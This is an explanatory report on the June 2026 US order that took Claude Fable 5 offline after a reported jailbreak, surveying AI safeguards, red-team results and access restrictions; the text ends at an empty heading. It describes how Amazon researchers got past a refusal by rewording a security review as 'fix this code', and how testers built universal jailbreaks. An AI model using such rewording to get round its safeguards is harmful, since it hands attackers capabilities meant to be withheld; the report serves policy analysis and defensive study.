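# Does discovering a jailbreak justify restricting access to an AI model?

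## What is a jailbreak, and what does restricting a model involve?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should have blocked. Safeguards limit misuse of the model. They include training it to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and controlling who has an account. People have been finding jailbreaks for about as long as the public has had chatbots, and developers have mostly responded by fixing the fault. In June 2026, however, the US government responded to one by barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for 19 days.

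### How a hosted model refuses a request

Most people who use a leading AI model never have a copy of it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Users send requests to those servers, which run the model and send back its answers. A model offered this way is called a hosted model, and hosting gives the developer several places to stop a request.

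The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, which lets a developer remove dangerous material before the model learns it. Next, in refusal training, people rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to teach it to decline dangerous requests. While the model is in use, a safety classifier (a separate, smaller AI system) checks requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. Account controls determine who may use the model and on what terms. Finally, the developer can monitor past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single message reveals.

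Developers stack these layers because each of them fails some of the time. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to an international scientific review of AI safety, compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request has to find a hole in all of them. This approach is usually called defence in depth. A report of a jailbreak therefore needs a closer look, since it may concern only one layer. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for jailbreak tests run with the classifiers that protect the public version switched off. A successful jailbreak in such a test shows a weakness in the refusal training, but not that a customer could have obtained the same answer.

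Two products can also differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer and is for selected partners in Project Glasswing. That programme gives chosen organisations Anthropic's strongest cyber-capable models for defensive work. The worry is that a good enough jailbreak would let anyone who had it use Fable as if it were Mythos.

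The line between allowed and forbidden requests is hard to draw in cybersecurity because much of the work is dual use, meaning useful for both harmful and legitimate purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may plan to repair the code or to attack it, and the request reads the same either way. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited (such as writing ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign (such as debugging). Penetration tests that a company commissions on its own systems fall in the high-risk class. The legitimacy of such work depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier cannot reliably determine either from the text of a request.

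### What counts as a jailbreak

In a harmless example, a publisher sets up a chatbot to discuss a new detective novel and builds it to withhold the murderer's name. A reader asks for the name and gets a polite refusal. The reader then hides the question inside an innocent-looking task, and the chatbot reveals the name. The reader got it through wording alone, without breaking into a computer or copying a file.

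A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, as when that wording gets the murderer's name and nothing else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of prohibited behaviours with the same technique, as when the reader can use that wording to get almost anything the publisher has ruled out.

Sources differ on how wide a range of requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of an early text that users could add to almost any question, whether about hacking, biological weapons or sex. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* uses the term for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, so one field is enough. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, uses it for techniques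 that work across a range of harmful request categories, and reports finding one in every system it has tested. A developer's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its model can therefore mean different things, depending on which definition the developer uses.

People also dispute how little a bypass can achieve and still count as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a class of "minor" jailbreaks, which only get past the blocks on requests that the company refuses out of caution but believes are probably harmless. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 that researchers had reported by then into this class. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in drawing it because it wanted to put the model back on sale. Shortly after the model's launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker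 claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Tricks that make a model reveal its standing instructions are an easier case, and Anthropic does not count them as a cyber risk because it publishes those instructions itself.

A jailbreak is also different from unauthorised access. Someone who borrows another person's account, or buys access through a middleman in a country where the developer does not sell, can use the model, but it still refuses the same requests. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes "transfer station" services that relay requests through Claude accounts held overseas. Their customers have evaded a sales rule without necessarily evading any classifiers.

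Theft of a model's weights is more serious than a jailbreak. A thief could run the model on private machines, remove its refusals and use it without oversight. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that the industry's defences would hold against the best-equipped attackers. Theft and jailbreaks need different remedies, because a better classifier does not help once the weights are stolen, and securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from jailbreaking the model.

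### The possible responses, from mildest to most severe

CNAS lists four possible responses to a jailbreak, though a fuller list has seven. The four are patching the model, correcting its safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities, and ending public access.

1. Fix the specific bypass. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique behind the Fable 5 order, and reports that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Even this narrow repair had a price, because the classifier also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging.
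2. Block more requests. The developer widens the set of requests that the safeguards stop, in the hope of catching variants that nobody has found yet. False positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake, rise with it. The change need not apply to everyone: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.
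3. Send risky requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 worked this way from its first day. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its answers) to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Early company figures in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) had at least 95% of sessions running entirely on Fable.
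4. Ban accounts. A ban requires evidence, and evidence requires records, which is one reason Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days. It stops only the people the developer has caught, and they may come back under another name.
5. Require identity checks. Under verified access, the developer gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI started such a scheme for cybersecurity work in February 2026, and by April, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported, was planning to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.
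6. Limit access by country or nationality. The limit shuts out everyone on the wrong side of it, whatever they wanted the model for.
7. Withdraw the model, making it unavailable to all its users, for a time or for good.

The order is rough. A user may well prefer an answer from a weaker model to a flat refusal, and a fix that blocks too many harmless requests can be more of a nuisance than an identity check. The measures up to and including account bans let people who have done nothing wrong keep their access, even if the model does less for them. Identity checks, national limits and withdrawal can take the model, or its strongest functions, away from people who have never misused it. People usually have these last three measures in mind when they argue about restricting access.

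National limits can be based on location, ownership or citizenship, and some are much easier to apply than others. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for customers buying Claude through Google Cloud allowed use only in countries the company supported. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also barred companies more than 50% owned from places such as China, wherever those companies operate. The US order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off access for everyone.

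### Who can take each step

The developer of a hosted model can take all seven. It is normally the only party that can take the first three, because they involve changing the model or the systems around it.

Cloud distributors have less control over access to a model than its developer does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell access to Claude through their own platforms. They can check their customers, close accounts, apply country limits and stop offering the model, but if one of them drops it, customers can still get it from the others or from the developer.

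A government normally doesn't control the servers that run a model, so it has to work through the companies. It can test a model and press for repairs. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix. A government can also issue orders, such as the June directive. That directive was an export control, a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and CNAS describes it as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

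Developers can also restrict a model before anyone depends on it. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Developers can also provide a model's results to customers without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and give customers only a finished result, such as a suggested fix, so customers cannot request anything else.

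### Why none of this works on a released open-weight model

Every response on the list depends on a company controlling the user's access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it without such a company. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and whoever runs the model can leave out the classifiers. Users don't need an account, so the developer cannot ban or identify them through one. A copy on a private computer in another country will keep working regardless of what a court or ministry decides. The user may not even need a jailbreak, because a modest amount of further training can remove the refusals altogether.

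Bengio and colleagues allow one partial exception. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which deters many casual users, though more determined ones can look for a copy elsewhere. The more effective measures come before release. The same review reports that removing harmful material from the training data can protect a model against later tampering ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of worst-case misuse that include deliberately retraining the model for harm, on the ground that the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed once the weights are public.

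This also matters for hosted models. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. An ability a company withholds today may soon be available in a downloadable model, and in some cases it already is.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about restricting a model after a jailbreak are often answering different questions: whether the risk warrants a restriction, whether the restriction would reduce the risk, and why the people who imposed it did so.

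Whether the risk warrants a restriction depends mostly on capability gain, also called uplift, meaning what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools allow. Anthropic's main objection to the June order was that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. If that is right, the risk was small, however clever the prompts were.

A restriction can fail to reduce even a grave risk. If a jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability that an open-weight model already in circulation also has, withdrawing the hosted model would considerably inconvenience its honest users but delay an attacker by only a few hours. Conversely, an easy fix can sometimes remove nearly all of a modest danger.

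The motive for a restriction is a separate question, and it is seldom clear from the restriction itself. When Anthropic tightened its ownership rule in 2025, it warned that Chinese-controlled firms might use Claude to serve military and intelligence agencies, or to build rival models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. The first reason concerns security, while the second is at least partly commercial. A restriction can make people safer even if a company profits from it, and a sole concern for public safety doesn't guarantee that it will work.

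## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline?

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on the night of 12 June 2026 because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using it, and the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A day earlier, Amazon's chief executive had told the US Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. These events are fairly well established, but the parties still disagree about how much the bypass exposed and whether Anthropic refused to fix it. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people on one side or the other.

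### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic says that by then the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable's safeguards, which means trying to break them, with permission, to find weaknesses. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that UK AISI took a few hours to build a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to malicious tasks that the model carries out in several steps using software tools. It never got the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish, and it cautioned that the test was too short to show how Fable's safeguards compared with others. By this account, UK AISI had got further before the launch than the Amazon researchers later would, and Anthropic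 went ahead with the release.

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the planned launch date several times and the government did not object. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic makes the stronger claim that it had explicit approval. But the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed a week before the launch set up only voluntary testing, so officials had no formal approval to give.

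### What the Amazon researchers did

Two parties, Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, have publicly described the Amazon report. Anthropic asked Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

By her account, the researchers used open-source software with flaws listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and code they wrote themselves with flaws planted in it. Planting new flaws is a sensible precaution, because a model cannot have read about them in training. The researchers gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model and asked them to review it for security issues. Fable refused, but it complied when they then asked the models to "fix this code". In several further manual steps, the researchers turned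 the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

The second request reveals much of what the first would have. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Anyone who reads the repair therefore learns where the flaw was. A test script can reveal more, because one way to check a repair is to try the attack, and an attack that fails on the repaired program may well work on the original. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code, a small program showing that an attacker can exploit a flaw.

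Anthropic later said that Fable itself had produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. In its 12 June statement, the company had mentioned only the discovery of "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which made the finding sound milder than it was.

Fable's safeguards had blocked a security review, and a reworded request obtained much of what the review would have contained. That is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic calls it a bypass. Moussouris denies that it was a bypass at all, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day and need AI to help them. She is more persuasive when she argues that the technique gave access to little. The report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. As she describes it, the technique also didn't unlock the ability that Kahn says made Mythos notable, which was finding several flaws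 and chaining them into a whole attack without human help.

### Anthropic's retest

Anthropic then found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also tested eight models on the single exploit, and all of them reproduced the demonstration. Five were its own (three versions of Claude Opus, from 4.6 to 4.8, along with Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), two were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and the last was Kimi K2.7. Haiku is much smaller than Fable, so the exploit cannot have been very demanding.

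The company ran this test itself, with a great deal at stake, and its account leaves out the prompts and the number of attempts. About 100 security professionals provided some outside support by signing an open letter stating that GPT-5.5, the latest Claude Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could review code for flaws in a similar way, though Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. The government was also well placed to catch a false claim, since it knew of the report and has its own testing body.

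Still, the retest covers only the flaws in the Amazon report. It does not show what "fix this code" would have obtained from Fable on harder software, where the underlying model is stronger than any of the eight. Officials seem to have reasoned this way. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, Haiku's ability to produce the same exploit hardly matters, because a gap in Fable's safeguards might give users access to abilities that Haiku lacks. Nobody has published a test of whether this gap did.

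### From Amazon to the White House

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the finding reached the administration. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the vulnerability to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

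In POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) found it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request or on its own initiative. The two accounts are compatible, and both make Amazon look less like an informer.

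At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' sources. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither outlet names the five. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The difference matters because if five companies had separately found serious bypasses, retesting the Amazon report would address only a small part of the evidence against Fable.

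On Friday morning Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials. They also had Amazon's findings sent to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and codes. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). A White House official told POLITICO that they felt they had "proof". The NSA's analysis is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency removed the guardrails itself or only judged from Amazon's work that others could.

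### The order and the shutdown

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to senior officials in three calls that day. He argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a jailbreak that removes all safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official.

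Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg, which had seen a copy, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export rules treat supplying controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 that night, but its other models stayed available.

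Anthropic described the total shutdown as the "net effect" of the order, which suggests that it was a by-product. But in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to come down, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The official's account makes better sense of the order. An American criminal could have typed "fix this code" as easily as a foreign one, so barring only foreigners would have been an odd remedy for a jailbreak, though it was a quick way to get the model taken down.

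Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. No repair to Fable could have met that condition. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. However, officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, so they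 already had export controls in mind when Jassy called.

### Sacks's account and Anthropic's

On 13 June, David Sacks became the first named advocate of the administration's case when he posted it on X. Sacks had been the White House's AI chief and was by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had jailbroken the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks presented this as his belief after conversations with people inside and outside government, and did not claim to have been on the calls.

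| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened | The full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business | Routine defensive work, with nothing unique to Mythos, according to Anthropic | Descriptions of the Amazon report by Anthropic and Moussouris, and Anthropic's summary of its retest |
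| What officials asked for | A repair or a withdrawal, according to Sacks | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat, according to a source in Axios | The directive, which gives no reason and sets no repair as a condition |
| How Anthropic answered | It refused, according to Sacks | It never refused to fix anything, according to a source in Fox Business | Nothing from the calls themselves |
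| How the talks went | Officials spent hours "begging" for cooperation, according to one in POLITICO | Nobody begged or asked, according to a person close to the company in POLITICO | Nothing from the calls themselves |

Officials said they had been told Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false".

Each side had reasons to prefer its own version. Anthropic had a product off the market, had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It would benefit if the jailbreak was seen as trivial and the government as unreasonable. The administration had just taken an unprecedented step against an American company it had been fighting for months, and that step would be easier to justify if the flaw was serious and the company had been stubborn. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of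 using fear to win regulation that would favour it. Moussouris had spent years working to get defensive security exempted from export controls, and she read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation.

Amazon's interests are harder to judge. GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers. A false alarm about Fable would have cost it money. This makes it somewhat more likely that its researchers had found a real bypass, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the bypass was.

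The charge that Anthropic "refused" combines two requests, one to withdraw the model and one to repair it. The accounts of the first differ less than they seem to, since Amodei did not agree to take the model down and Anthropic has never said that he did. On the second, Anthropic's complaint that officials gave it no details is fair, since even the formal order contained none. But Amazon had already told the company about the bypass, and Anthropic's statement that night described the technique and argued that other models could do the same. Anthropic knew enough to start work on a repair without the government's explanation. It could hardly have finished in an afternoon, though, given that the version officials eventually accepted came more than two weeks later, so demanding an immediate fix meant, in practice, demanding that the model be withdrawn.

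### The talks

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. On Monday they met at the Commerce Department with researchers from CAISI and staff from the national cyber director's office. Lutnick joined by telephone from the G7 summit in France. The controls remained in place after the meetings. WIRED's sources said that officials still believed a user could disable some of Fable's guardrails and reach the stronger abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic still thought the concern was overblown. The department was willing to see Fable return, but probably only once the company had fully resolved the jailbreak.

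In an interview published on 19 June, Trump told Axios (2026) that he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat now, "but a week ago, maybe". Fable nevertheless stayed offline for 12 more days.

A US official later told Axios that Anthropic came in wanting to show that it had already solved the problem and was only making final adjustments. CAISI and the NSA judged those changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The agency heads then approved the result one by one. If the official is right, the government at least tested the fix and required more work, which is better than simply waiting for Anthropic to show deference. But the official is anonymous, and the account omits what the first version failed to block.

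Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable. The main safeguard on Mythos is the choice of who gets it, and the government could settle that with a list. Fable was for the general public, so it had to rely on its safeguards rather than on limiting who could use it. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), but Anthropic described the approved set as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

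On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented, an export-law term for the risk that technology reaches people who should not have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved American organisations that day because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners.

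### The new classifier

Anthropic fixed the problem with an extra safety classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time. The company says that in a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against a determined person who kept rewording the request.

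Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. If Anthropic's figure is accurate, she was wrong about the first part, because the company did block the technique. But the fix also caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging, which is the kind of weakening she predicted.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. In Anthropic's retest, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit. If the retest is right, a person who repeats the Amazon experiment today may get much the same help from the weaker model. On Anthropic's view of the case, that is harmless, but it also means that the new classifier achieved very little. The classifier is justified only if officials were right to worry about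 what the technique might get Fable to do on harder problems.

### What Amazon, Commerce and CAISI have said for themselves

Amazon has said almost nothing beyond one statement, which its spokespeople gave to several outlets, that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. It did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested Fable. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon during the shutdown and that Amazon is now helping to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

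The Commerce Department has said more, though not about the flaw itself. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, neither confirmed nor denied the reports about Jassy. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026), but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department handles this, and pointed to CAISI. That is the government's clearest statement on the record that it had evidence of its own, but Kessler did not describe the evidence or say when CAISI had gathered it. The timing matters because little more than a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, and the only check that press accounts place in that interval was by the NSA. In September, Lutnick was asked whether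 he trusted Amodei. "They've done what we asked," he said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), but he did not say what the department had asked for.

The public has only secondhand accounts of CAISI's opinion, and they leave different impressions. The unnamed US official said CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That could be praise for both sets or only for the new one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, in Infosecurity Magazine, takes it to mean only the new one. The difference matters because, if the praise covers both, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the government to shut the model down.

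## Can any model be made proof against jailbreaks?

Probably no model can be made proof against jailbreaks. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully robust, and UK AISI has broken every system it has tested. CAISI's researchers could therefore be right that Fable 5's safeguards are extraordinarily strong, even though Amazon's researchers got past them. But models differ enormously in how much time, money and skill it takes to jailbreak them. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking one leading model would cost about $58 and jailbreaking another would cost more than $14,000, if its methods could jailbreak that one at all.

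### Why several imperfect layers beat one

Three safeguards that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their misses are unrelated. If the same wording gets past all three, they still miss one in ten, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Developers therefore want safeguards that fail on different requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to make a model proof against jailbreaks. The researchers combined a safety classifier, which reads the text of a conversation, with a probe, a detector that uses very little compute and reads the protected model's internal activity as it writes. The classifier's mistakes overlapped less with the probe's than with those of a second classifier, and the pair stopped more attacks than either could alone. OpenAI added similar detectors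 to two of its three GPT-5.6 models, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI also relies on the number of steps between a forbidden answer and a catastrophe. Someone who gets past the safeguards once will usually have to do it again at the next step, which gives the company another chance to stop them. This works well against a narrow jailbreak but is much less reassuring against a universal one, because the same technique may work at every step.

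Developers could avoid much of this trouble by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, gives two reasons why this is only a partial solution. Defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a model can sometimes piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. The ability therefore often stays in the model, and safeguards have to keep people from using it.

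### The threshold and the safety margin

A safety classifier scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. If some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, as many do in cybersecurity, no threshold can stop every attack without blocking some honest users.

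Developers can reduce the trade-off by checking exchanges in two stages. In Anthropic's system, the probe screens every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a slower, more accurate classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag only triggers the second check. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. An earlier version had refused 0.38%, about one in 260. Both versions were designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few customers have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions on these. A cyber classifier with an equally low rate would be much harder to build.

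Anthropic deliberately set the threshold for Fable 5's cyber safeguards low enough to block many requests that it believed were harmless. The company calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Its diagram of the system orders requests from plainly benign ones, to those in the margin, to ambiguous ones that could come from either a defender or an attacker, and finally to clearly harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits.

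A bypass can therefore beat the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic's "minor" jailbreaks, the Amazon technique among them, are bypasses of this kind.

That is a coherent account of how a jailbreak can be real and still minor, but Anthropic decides where the margin ends, and its own diagram doesn't fit the Amazon case well. The caption gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, one step beyond the margin. The Amazon researchers got Fable to find vulnerabilities and, once, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's definition allows a minor jailbreak to "sometimes" reach ambiguous behaviour, but the diagram doesn't quite support the more comforting claim that this one only reached the margin.

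As with Anthropic's retest, mild outputs show only the minimum a jailbreak technique can do, unless someone also tests it on seriously harmful requests.

### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

In Anthropic's tests, published in January 2026, outside participants in a bounty programme tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A jailbreak counted as universal if it obtained all eight answers with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would provide. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the participants found no universal jailbreak. Only one attack obtained answers to more than five of the questions, and it took 30 hours to develop.

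This result is good but narrower than it sounds. It concerns weapons, so it doesn't show how well Fable's cyber safeguards would hold. There were also too few successful attacks to prove that the new system was better than the previous one, which had yielded five serious attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about two, and the participants found one.

Participants in the bounty programme did not find a universal jailbreak for that previous version either. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Many failed attempts are therefore weak evidence about what a better-equipped attacker could do.

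### What expert attackers achieve

UK AISI's testers are among the better-equipped attackers. In April 2026 they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Jailbreaking Fable 5 took the testers a similar time for single questions and about two days for tasks the model carries out with software tools.

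OpenAI put far more effort into GPT-5.6, which it released in July. It used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI estimates that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. UK AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and took steps against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

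The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, because the tricks needed to get past the safeguards also confuse it. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A jailbreak that weakens the model this much is less useful to an attacker. Developers can't count on this loss, however, and it seems to matter less as models improve.

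Defensive work can still make models harder to jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The gain was confined to areas where companies had made an effort. On one model, Davies said, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not inherently much safer, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance in UK AISI's data.

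### What a cheap attack achieves

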